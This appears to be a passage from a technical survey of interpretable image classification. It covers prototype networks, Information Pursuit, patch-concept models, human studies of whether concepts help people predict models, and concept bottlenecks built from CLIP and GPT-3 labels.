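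On PartImageNet, PIP-Net classified 85% of images correctly with 262 prototypes, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. A classifier that uses only the dataset's yes-or-no part labels can get only about 12% right. Discovered patches can be more specific than those labels, since one prototype could represent, for example, the head of a particular kind of snake.

Kůr and colleagues count PIP-Net as a concept bottleneck because its final layer receives only presence scores between 0 and 1. PIP-Net could therefore leak information, as other soft bottlenecks do, although its training pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. Rounding the scores would show how much of the 85% depends on leakage.

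### Does the displayed patch explain the score?

To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. The box can be misleading, because the similarity may also depend on pixels outside it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) found that in most such models, each cell of the map can depend on every pixel of the image. The lowest average was for a network called VGG19, where each cell could depend on about 70% of the image. When the box surrounds a woodpecker's head, the score may therefore depend partly on its wings or on the tree.

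In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) used bird photographs to test how much the rest of the image matters in practice. For each photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and searched for small changes to the pixels outside its box that would reduce the similarity. If only the box mattered, no such change could have an effect. In one example the similarity fell by 75%, and in others the box moved. ProtoPNet was the most affected of four prototype models on all but one of the measures.

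In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to see and made ProtoPNet match a stored patch showing a bird's head to a bird's stomach. The model still identified the species correctly. This experiment, Sacha and colleagues' test, and Raman and colleagues' search for damaging pixels all use changes that are unlikely to occur by chance.

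Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment is more realistic. They saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the image. When they showed the model uncompressed pictures of those species, the similarities to the prototypes dropped sharply, although people can hardly see the difference. The prototypes evidently depended on the compression traces, but a person shown a patch would think of the bird's plumage. Hospitals that use different scanners could have a similar problem, and a misleading patch would be harder to notice in a medical image than in a photograph of a bird.

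Several methods reduce these problems. Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet limits how much of the image each cell can depend on and displays exactly that region. They report accuracy competitive with other prototype models. Sacha and colleagues run each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. This made all four models less sensitive to changes outside the box, but increased training time by about 40%. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images also helps, but somewhat reduces accuracy.

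PIP-Net's consistent prototypes don't show that a classifier can decide from a few patches alone. Even if the patches for each prototype almost always show the same body part, the scores may still depend on the image around them.

A correctly placed box can also leave it unclear whether the shape, colour or texture matters. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore illustrates each prototype with several training patches. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the prototype probably represents that colour. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of the original models. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that unclear prototypes remain a problem in PIP-Net too, and it lets users adjust them.

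### Information Pursuit: asking one question at a time

If a classifier reads only the patches it selects, the rest of the image cannot influence its decision. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) does this with Information Pursuit, an algorithm from 1996. The user supplies a set of questions about the image. The algorithm first picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about the class. It then uses the answers so far to pick each next question, and stops when one class is probable enough or no remaining question would help much.

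Suppose a bird is equally likely to be a crow, a scarlet tanager, a cardinal or a blue jay, and that the answers are always correct.

| Question | Species for which the answer is yes | Information at the start | Information after "no red belly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly? | Tanager, cardinal | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Black wings? | Crow, tanager | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cone-shaped beak? | Cardinal | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

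The first two questions are equally good, so the algorithm picks either. If it learns that the belly isn't red, only the crow and the blue jay remain. The beak question is then useless, and the wing question identifies the bird. The explanation is the list of questions and answers, which contains everything the prediction depends on.

With hundreds of questions, it is hard to estimate how informative each one is. An ordinary decision tree estimates this from the training images that match all the answers so far, and soon runs out of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train a generative model, which learns how the answers and the class vary together. This raised accuracy from 90.2% to 96.8% on handwritten digits, and from 68.8% to 76.7% on birds.

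### Patches on digits, attributes on birds

For the digits, each question is which pixels appear in the patch at a particular position. The pixels are either black or white, so the answer is an exact pattern. In one example, where the digit was a 6, the first patch, near the centre, contained a vertical stroke, which suggested a 1. The second, slightly lower, contained a horizontal stroke, which left 2, 3, 6 and 8 as the likely digits. After four patches, the model gave 6 a probability of more than 90%.

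Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried four patch sizes and counted how many patches the algorithm needed to be 99% confident. They report the average number of pixels for the smallest and largest sizes. For the other two, multiplying the number of patches by their size gives only an upper limit on that average, because patches can overlap.

| Patch size | Average number of patches | Average number of pixels |
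|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| 2×2 | 9.6 | at most 38 |
| 3×3 | 5.2 | at most 47 |
| 4×4 | 4.6 | 54.7 |

Larger patches make the list shorter but reveal more of the image, so 4×4 needs the fewest patches and 1×1 the fewest pixels. The choice of size therefore depends on a judgement about what people can interpret. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose 3×3 as the best compromise, because a single pixel means little to a person, a 3×3 patch can show an edge, and a larger patch may contain several features at once. The best size for a photograph could be quite different.

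For the birds, the questions were the 312 yes-or-no attributes in CUB. The algorithm used 14.7 of them on average. For a great crested flycatcher, four species were still likely after the first five answers. The answer about a black breast made two of these unlikely, and the answer about the colour of the back did the same for a third. After nine questions, the model gave one species a probability of 99%.

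| | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 3×3 patch | Labelled attribute |
| Number of classes | 10 | 200 |
| Questions available | 676 | 312 |
| Questions asked, on average | 5.2 | 14.7 |
| Accuracy with the questions asked | 96.8% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy with all the questions | 99.1% | 76.8% |
| Best ordinary network | 99.8% | 82.7% |

In both experiments, a small share of the questions gave most of the accuracy of the full set. On the birds, the other 297 or so attributes added almost no accuracy. An explanation that lists only the questions used is therefore much shorter than one that lists all the concept values in a bottleneck.

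The experiments don't show whether patches or attributes are the better unit, because they tested attributes on birds and patches on digits. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. A yes-or-no answer about an attribute provides at most 1 bit, but a patch of nine black or white pixels can form 512 patterns, so it can provide more. We would expect the birds to need more questions whichever unit is better. The digits are also centred, so a position means roughly the same thing in every image, whereas in bird photographs it might show a wing in one and sky in another. A fair comparison would use both kinds of question on the same images.

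The two kinds of answer also differ in reliability. The algorithm reads the pixels of a digit directly, but it gets the bird attributes from a neural network that processes the whole photograph. Like the bottlenecks trained on the same majority labels, that network may infer a belly attribute from the species instead of from the belly itself, and the short list of attributes doesn't show whether it did.

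Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared their patches with the same number of patches chosen by heatmaps of an ordinary network. On the digits, Information Pursuit reached 96.8% accuracy, against 88.0% for the best heatmap method. On small pictures of clothing, the heatmap's patches did better, with 88.4% against 85.6%, and also beat the 87.6% that the generative model achieved with all the patches. This is possible because the heatmap method chose patches using the whole picture and the network's prediction, so the choice itself could reveal the class. Information Pursuit chooses each patch using only the earlier answers, so its choices reveal nothing beyond those answers.

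### G-CBM: a few patch concepts for each image

Single black and white patches are too simple for photographs of skin. G-CBM, a model that Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Heatmaps*, groups patches into discovered concepts and uses only the concepts that are strong enough in a given image. It works in five steps:

1. Cut the training images into overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, and run each patch separately through a finished network.
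2. Use matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT, to find between 6 and 16 concept directions in the activations.
3. For a new image, calculate how much of each concept every patch contains, and set amounts below a threshold to zero.
4. For each concept, average the activations of the image's patches, weighted by the amount of that concept.
5. Pass these averages to a small network in which each concept can influence the others, and which then predicts the class.

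Running the patches separately avoids the main objection to ProtoPNet, because the amount of a concept in a patch can't depend on pixels outside that patch. But step 4 passes on a whole vector of activations for each concept, which can contain unrelated information, as in a concept embedding model. So even when G-CBM uses only two concepts, its decision may depend on much more than two recognisable properties.

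Hossain and colleagues tested how well G-CBM distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in HAM10000, about 7,000 images of skin lesions. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random melanoma a higher melanoma score than a random mole.

| Underlying network | Ordinary classifier | G-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.891 | 0.923 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.901 | 0.907 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.912 | 0.892 |

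G-CBM did better than the ordinary classifier with ResNet-50, using an average of only 3.8 of its 9 concepts per image, but did worse with MobileNet-V2. Across all four datasets in the study, it always improved on the ordinary classifier with ResNet-50 and never did with MobileNet-V2. Overall, it did better in 6 of the 12 comparisons. The average gain of 3.7% that Hossain and colleagues emphasise applies only to ResNet-50, so it isn't evidence that patch concepts generally improve accuracy.

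G-CBM also scored close to methods that use human concept labels. On Derm7pt, another set of skin images, its AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.886 for the best of these methods and 0.856 for the next best. On PH2, which has only 200 images, its AUC was 0.960, compared with 0.982 for the best of these methods.

The best patch size depends on the images. Hossain and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50, varying the size of the patches and the overlap between them.

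| Patch width | HAM10000 | PH2 | Derm7pt | Ambulances and camper vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.828 | 0.980 |
| 48 pixels | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.835 | 0.972 |
| 70 pixels | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.984 |
| 96 pixels | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.991 |
| 112 pixels | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.845 | 0.989 |

The smallest patches worked best on HAM10000 and PH2, but on the vehicles they did worse than the ordinary classifier. A small patch may show enough of the pigment in a mole but too little of the side of an ambulance. But many of the differences are slight, and the overlap was smaller for the 96-pixel patches than for the others. The researchers chose 70 pixels as a compromise for all four datasets. They made this choice using results from the test images, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

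Patches of any fixed size can split a structure, such as the border of a lesion. Overlapping patches reduce this problem. Hossain and colleagues suggest instead using segments that follow the outlines in the image, as ACE does.

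## Which concepts do people understand and find useful?

Researchers have to test a concept on people to find out whether it means anything to them, whereas they can compute a network's accuracy or a reconstruction error without showing anyone an explanation. Experiments have tested whether people can see that a concept's examples belong together, whether they can name it, and whether it helps them predict what the model will do. Success in one doesn't guarantee success in the others. A group of green patches may obviously belong together, but one person might call it "grass" and another "background", and neither name may help anyone predict the model's next answer.

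### Seeing that the examples belong together

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which image in each set was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen of the questions used concepts that ACE had found by grouping image segments, and fifteen used human-labelled concepts from Broden. On average, people answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the Broden questions correctly. Guessing would give 17%.

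In this experiment, the same people did the same task with discovered and labelled concepts, so the comparison is fair. But the task was too easy to reveal much of a difference. ACE had also discarded the segments that fitted each group least well, so the result applies to its filtered examples.

Fel and colleagues used a harder version of the odd-one-out test to evaluate CRAFT, which finds concepts as directions in the network's activations. They showed people five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to pick the odd one out. For the class "chain saw", for example, four crops might show the engine and one the blade. The 36 participants who worked in machine learning were right 70% of the time and the 37 others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the narrower sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in an earlier layer, the scores rose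 to 75% and 67%, but only the increase among participants outside machine learning was statistically significant.

These lower scores don't show that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent than ACE's, because the two studies used different images and people, and the odd one out is harder to spot when it resembles the rest.

### Agreeing on a name

In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people two sets of four segments, one from a single ACE concept and one picked at random from the same class, and asked which was more meaningful. People chose the concept's segments 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

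When people named the patches for one concept, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names suggest different explanations. A user could check whether the network relies on faces by covering them in some photographs, but "person" could also refer to clothes or posture, which this would not test. Even a name that everyone agrees on may not describe what the network uses, since people can only name what they notice in the patches.

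It is hard to judge whether 56% is low, because the experiment did not also ask people to name labelled concepts. People also had to provide a word even if they saw no pattern. In a study of 72 people in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), participants could answer "no pattern". In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people described only the concepts they considered recognisable, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were instead of counting identical words.

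### Recognising labelled concepts in a picture

Users still have to recognise a labelled concept in an image. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, with 125 people and a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. People in three groups each saw ten photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group, and marked the concepts that were present. A weighted sum of the marked concepts then gave a score to each of four possible scenes, like the last layer of a simple bottleneck. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

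| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people marked | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene matched the model's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concept labels led to that answer, so marking every concept correctly would have given 100%. This means more than a third of the predictions were wrong because people missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. The advantage over example images was less than five percentage points, which is small given how much individual scores varied.

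Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, though their results don't show a sharp limit at that number. People's recognition of concepts fell most between 8 and 16, while the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32, the longest list in the task. The limit comes mainly from a separate question about preferences, in which people weighed the length of a list against how many of the model's predictions it explained correctly. Of the participants, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64.

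A list of 32 concepts is therefore better treated as the longest that many people will accept. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses far more, with 112 attributes. Bogani and colleagues limited their email and sparrow models to six concepts to make them easier to use.

### The same network, explained with different labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an explanation can depend heavily on the labelled images used to produce it. They explained the same scene classifier with ADE20k and with Pascal, two of the image collections in Broden. The most important concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road when they used Pascal.

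Network Dissection, which labels single units, gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units compared when it used Pascal instead of ADE20k. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two datasets' TCAV vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Both vectors usually separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well.

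This is possible because many directions can separate the same two sets of images. Concepts also appear at different rates in different datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and "dog" was important for cornfields only when the researchers used Pascal. They advise choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but this is often impossible because few large datasets have concept labels.

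Some concepts are also harder for a network to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" with a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well classifiers recognised the scene and its concepts using normalised average precision, which allows comparisons between rare and common concepts. The classifiers scored 43% for bathrooms, 40% for toilets, 19% for showers and 10% for screen doors. The median was 7.6% across all the Broden concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scenes.

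If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms mainly by their showers. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the scene scores come from a network trained on scenes, while the concept scores come from simple linear classifiers added to an already trained network. A network can also combine many weak clues to recognise a scene. The result is therefore a good reason to check an explanation that cites showers, but doesn't prove it wrong.

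### Learning to predict the model

An explanation should help people predict what a model will do with images they haven't seen before. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, built a benchmark for this and tested it with 1,150 people. Each person goes through three rounds:

1. Study five images, each with the model's answer and an explanation.
2. Guess the model's answer for seven new images without seeing explanations.

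The researchers compare the guesses with those of other people who studied the same images and answers without explanations:

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them.

People predicted 94.5% of a model's answers on one task with Fel and colleagues' CRAFT explanations, and 61.6% without explanations. The usefulness score is the ratio of these two figures, 94.5 ÷ 61.6, or 1.53. A score below 1 means people did better without the explanations.

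The explanations are hidden during the test because they might give away the answer. A guess counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong, so people have to learn the model's mistakes too. A control group sees heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether people pay more attention just because there is something extra to look at. In the original study, this group's scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.02, so the irrelevant heatmaps gave no clear benefit and sometimes made predictions slightly worse.

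The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and people have to discover this bias. In the second, a model distinguishes the leaves of two plant families that most people can't tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 classifies kit foxes and red foxes, and half of the images are ones it gets wrong.

Fel and colleagues used the benchmark to compare heatmaps with discovered concepts.

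| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, example crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with a map of each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people a great deal with huskies and wolves, where one simple rule about the background explains the model's answers. On the leaves, it was only slightly better than the best heatmaps, which scored 1.13. On the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted 52% of the model's answers correctly, barely above chance, while people without explanations predicted 60%.

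The fox result is a problem for a popular argument for concepts. Colin and colleagues had found that no heatmap method helped with the foxes. They suggested that heatmaps failed because they show only which parts of an image a network uses, and both animals have similar ears and snouts. Concepts are meant to supply the missing information, but people did no better with ACE or CRAFT than with no explanation. A crop of a fox's ear may be no more informative than a heatmap over the ear if people don't know which detail of it matters. The model's mistakes may also follow no rule that people can learn from 15 images.

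Colin and colleagues also compared the usefulness of heatmaps with their faithfulness, measured by how far the class score falls when the pixels marked as important are removed. More faithful heatmaps were not more useful, and may have been slightly less useful. The researchers did not test concepts this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that a concept explanation that scores better on this measure helps people more.

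### A second test of CRAFT and ACE

CRAFT's score of 1.53 is weaker evidence of its usefulness than it appears. Fel and colleagues had only 22 to 32 people in each concept group, and they reused the earlier study's results for the heatmap and no-explanation groups. The people who saw concepts may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the explanations.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the benchmark with 465 people, including new groups who saw no explanations. They replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. They also tested their own method, which finds a few activations that are enough to reproduce the model's answer, then blurs parts of the image to see which regions those activations depend on.

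| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's large advantage on huskies and wolves disappeared. Only VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation, and only on the husky and wolf task. On otters and beavers, people without explanations already predicted 89% of the answers correctly, so perfect predictions would have scored only 1.12.

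Several changes could explain the different results. Geng and colleagues displayed every method's concepts as boxes on the image, which makes the comparison more uniform but may have removed much of what CRAFT normally shows. They also used more training images in the later rounds. Their fox task was easier too, since people without explanations predicted 86% of the answers, compared with 60% in the original study. Each team also found that its own method worked best. An independent test that displays each method as its inventors intended would be more convincing than either study.

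### Noticing that the model is wrong

Prototype models such as ProtoPNet explain an answer by matching parts of an image with stored patches. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people recognise mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Besides ProtoPNet, they tested ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet.

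In one task, people saw a single prediction about a bird and judged from the explanation whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right. The researchers hid the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only birds that the model classified correctly.

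| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right species picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between how often people believed correct and wrong predictions, but they still believed about half of its wrong ones.

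Grad-CAM's heatmaps seem to have helped people recognise the model's preferred answer more than judge whether it was correct, which makes its high score in the last column less impressive. When the model was wrong, people picked the right species only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when the researchers asked them which species the model had chosen, they were right 54% of the time.

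Kim and colleagues also asked people how similar the matched patches were. The ratings had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's similarity scores, and their correlation with ProtoTree's was only 0.06. This undermines explanations of the form "this looks like that", because patches the model scores as similar may not look similar to the user.

The study simplified the prototype explanations. It hid ProtoPNet's scores and weights, and had people make only the last two of up to ten ProtoTree decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how such models work. It also calls detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. The criticism is reasonable, but the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so showing everything might not have helped.

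People still valued having an explanation. On average, they would switch to a model without one only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points for a high-risk task such as driving.

Seeing labelled concepts sometimes helps people catch a model's mistakes, but not always. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw only the model's answer were right on 55% of the emails that the model got wrong, while people who also saw its concepts, but couldn't change them, were right on 68%. There was no significant improvement of this kind on the sparrows. In the study of skin images by Furby and colleagues, clinicians who didn't change any concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right on only about 70% of the images. The researchers see this as a sign of too much trust, but clinicians may also have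 agreed with the model because they reached the same diagnosis themselves.

### Comparing labelled and discovered concepts

Of these experiments, only the odd-one-out test of ACE and Broden compares labelled and discovered concepts on equal terms. It shows only that, for both kinds, examples of the same concept look alike to people. The benchmark results for ACE and CRAFT compare discovered concepts with each other and with heatmaps. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared labelled concepts with example images. The percentages from these studies can't be combined into a ranking because the tasks, images and participants differ.

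*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to a practical comparison. Participants mark irrelevant concepts for removal, such as snow in a model that should recognise wolves, both in PIP-Net, which shows discovered patches, and in a concept bottleneck whose concepts are words. The researchers deliberately added some potentially irrelevant words to the bottleneck's list, so finding more irrelevant concepts there would not show that words are easier to judge than patches.

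Nobody seems to have used the usefulness benchmark to compare labelled and discovered concepts, or tested whether people can handle as many patches as words. Repeating the naming test with examples of labelled concepts would also show how often people agree when a concept has a known name.

In a fair version of the husky and wolf task, someone who didn't know how the model worked would write the list of labelled concepts, as a user normally would. A researcher who already knew about the bias could easily include "snow", which would probably make the bias obvious. CRAFT and ACE would start from the model's images without that list, and participants would have to recognise the snow in the patches themselves.

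## Can models supply the labels instead of people?

Online workers gave about 330,000 answers to label the bird photographs. A language model can now write the list of concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP can estimate how well each concept fits each picture, so researchers can build a bottleneck model from class labels alone. But the workers looked at each bird to decide whether its wings were black. Without that step, researchers need another way to ensure that the value for "black wings" depends on whether the bird's wings are black.

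### From a class name to a prediction

Most of these methods follow the same recipe:

1. Give a language model the name of each class and ask it to list the attributes of that class.
2. Use a vision-language model to score every image against every attribute.
3. Train a linear layer to predict the class from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length and scores each picture-phrase pair by their cosine similarity. Even good matches often score below 0.3, although the maximum is 1, so it helps to compare each score with that concept's average over the training images. Suppose a model has to tell lemons from oranges and is given a photograph of a lemon.

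| Concept | CLIP score | Average score | Standard deviation | Standardised value | Weight for lemon | Weight for orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citrus fruit | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A yellow colour | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| An orange colour | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A steering wheel | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Lemon scores 2.0 × 0.5 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 2.2, and orange scores 2.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, so the model answers "lemon". The explanation is that the picture matches "a yellow colour" much better than the average picture does. The table has no value that marks yellow as present or absent, so it is less clear how to correct a value than in a bottleneck with yes-or-no labels.

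### Three versions of the recipe

| Model | Source of the concepts | How the model computes a concept value |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Labelled images from any dataset, or a database of everyday facts | Projects the network's activations onto a concept vector |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | Trains a new layer on any network to imitate CLIP's scores |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | Uses CLIP's scores directly |

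*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) converts a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. The method learns a vector for each concept as TCAV does, from 50 pairs of images that need not come from the network's training data. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, the method can instead use CLIP's vector for a word such as "stripes" as the concept vector, without any concept images. It then trains only the final linear layer.

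*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to list the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories, then filters the answers. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts. The filters removed 3 that were too long, 10 that nearly repeated a class name, 10 near-duplicates, 7 that CLIP hardly detected in the training images and 5 that the new layer could not learn. Without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still used similar filters, which cut the average list for a class from 26 concepts to 17.

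To train the new layer, Oikarinen and colleagues compare each neuron's values across the training images with CLIP's scores for its concept. They standardise and cube both sets of numbers before measuring their similarity, so a value two standard deviations above average becomes eight times as large as a value one standard deviation above. The final layer keeps 25 to 35 weights per class. On ImageNet, the model reached 72.0% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, against 76.1% for the original network. Without the limit on weights, it reached 74.1%, but the ten largest contributions explained almost none of a decision.

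LaBo, from Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues' *Language in a Bottle* (2022), splits 500 GPT-3 sentences per class into short phrases and removes class names. It then selects 50 phrases per class, favouring phrases that match few classes and a selection that covers the variety of the candidates. On the first criterion, a phrase that matches only one class scores 0, and one that matches four classes equally scores −ln 4, or −1.39. The final layer starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it.

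This head start helps when there are few training pictures. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy with one training picture per class, while a linear classifier on CLIP's image features averaged 51.7%. With all the training pictures, the classifier averaged 87.4% and LaBo 85.7%.

### A path around the concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their concepts were often insufficient, so they also tested a hybrid model. It keeps the trained concept layer fixed and adds a second linear layer, called the residual, that receives all of the network's activations.

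| Dataset | Original network | Labelled concepts | Labelled concepts and residual | CLIP concepts | CLIP concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| CUB birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% | – | – |

The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for the whole answer. In the paper's diagram of the method, the concepts give "zebra" a probability of 80%, and the residual raises it to 95%. If zebra had only one rival class, the difference between the two classes' scores would rise from 1.4 to 2.9, so the residual would contribute slightly more than the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changes the prediction when the concepts give a wrong answer, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concept list is poor.

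### Editing the whole model

An intervention corrects one prediction, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues also change the weights, which affects every later prediction. Suppose all the training pictures of tables also show a dog, and the weights for "table" are 2 for "dog", 1 for "wood" and 1 for "legs". A user can set the "dog" weight to zero and double the other two to keep the total at 4.

The researchers tested this in ten such situations, using new pictures without the misleading object. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6% when they removed the weight, and to 75.0% when they also rescaled the remaining weights. Retraining the final layer on pictures like the new ones gave 85.9%. Editing helped the hybrid model less, raising its accuracy from 65.7% to 71.3%, because the residual can still contain information about the dog.

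In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and removed those they thought would generalise badly. Nobody told them what the misleading object was. They removed between three and four concepts in about 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%.

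The experiment did not measure accuracy on the other classes, which the edits could have reduced. But it is some evidence that the concepts from CLIP meant roughly what their names suggested. The participants chose concepts by name, and their choices should have done no better than random ones if the names had been unrelated to the scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues edited their ImageNet model by hand too. Out of 50,000 predictions, five edits corrected 38 and made 17 others wrong. They also corrected the prediction for a single picture of a strainer, which the model had classified as a bonnet, by lowering the value for "a hat" from 2.7 to 0. But 0 on this scale means an average match, so it doesn't represent the absence of a hat.

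### Is the attribute in the picture?

Yang and colleagues asked online workers to check LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts. For each concept, workers saw the ten pictures with the highest CLIP scores and selected those that the phrase described. On average, they selected 14.1% of the pictures. When the researchers picked phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates instead of using LaBo's two criteria, workers selected 22.5%. Using the criteria raised classification accuracy slightly, from 85.1% to 85.7%, but made the concepts match people's judgement less well.

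Oikarinen and colleagues obtained a better result, with workers agreeing in 76% of ratings that a neuron's concept described the ten images that activated it most strongly, compared with 65% for automatically labelled neurons in an ordinary network. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because these workers rated all ten images together and LaBo's phrases are often longer and more specific. Both studies also examined only the highest-scoring pictures. A value for "black wings" could look right in those pictures but still come from the species in other pictures where the wings are hidden.

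Some attributes can't be seen in any picture. LaBo's top three concepts for the Arctic tern include where it breeds, and those for dermatofibroma, a skin growth, include "generally not painful". A photograph can still score highly on such a phrase if CLIP has learned to connect it with the species or disease. The phrase then works as another name for the class, even if the class name itself has been removed from the text.

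The choice of concept list also affects accuracy. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a general list gave accuracies 2 to 3 points higher than concepts a language model had written for each class, on all four networks tested. The paper attributes the difference to false and misleading associations in the language model's lists. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend having a human expert help with the list. In specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP may perform poorly, they prefer human labels if they exist.

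### Random words classify nearly as well

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with phrases of one to five random English words. The random phrases worked as well as the attributes for classifying birds when there were 512 of them, and only slightly worse when there were 256.

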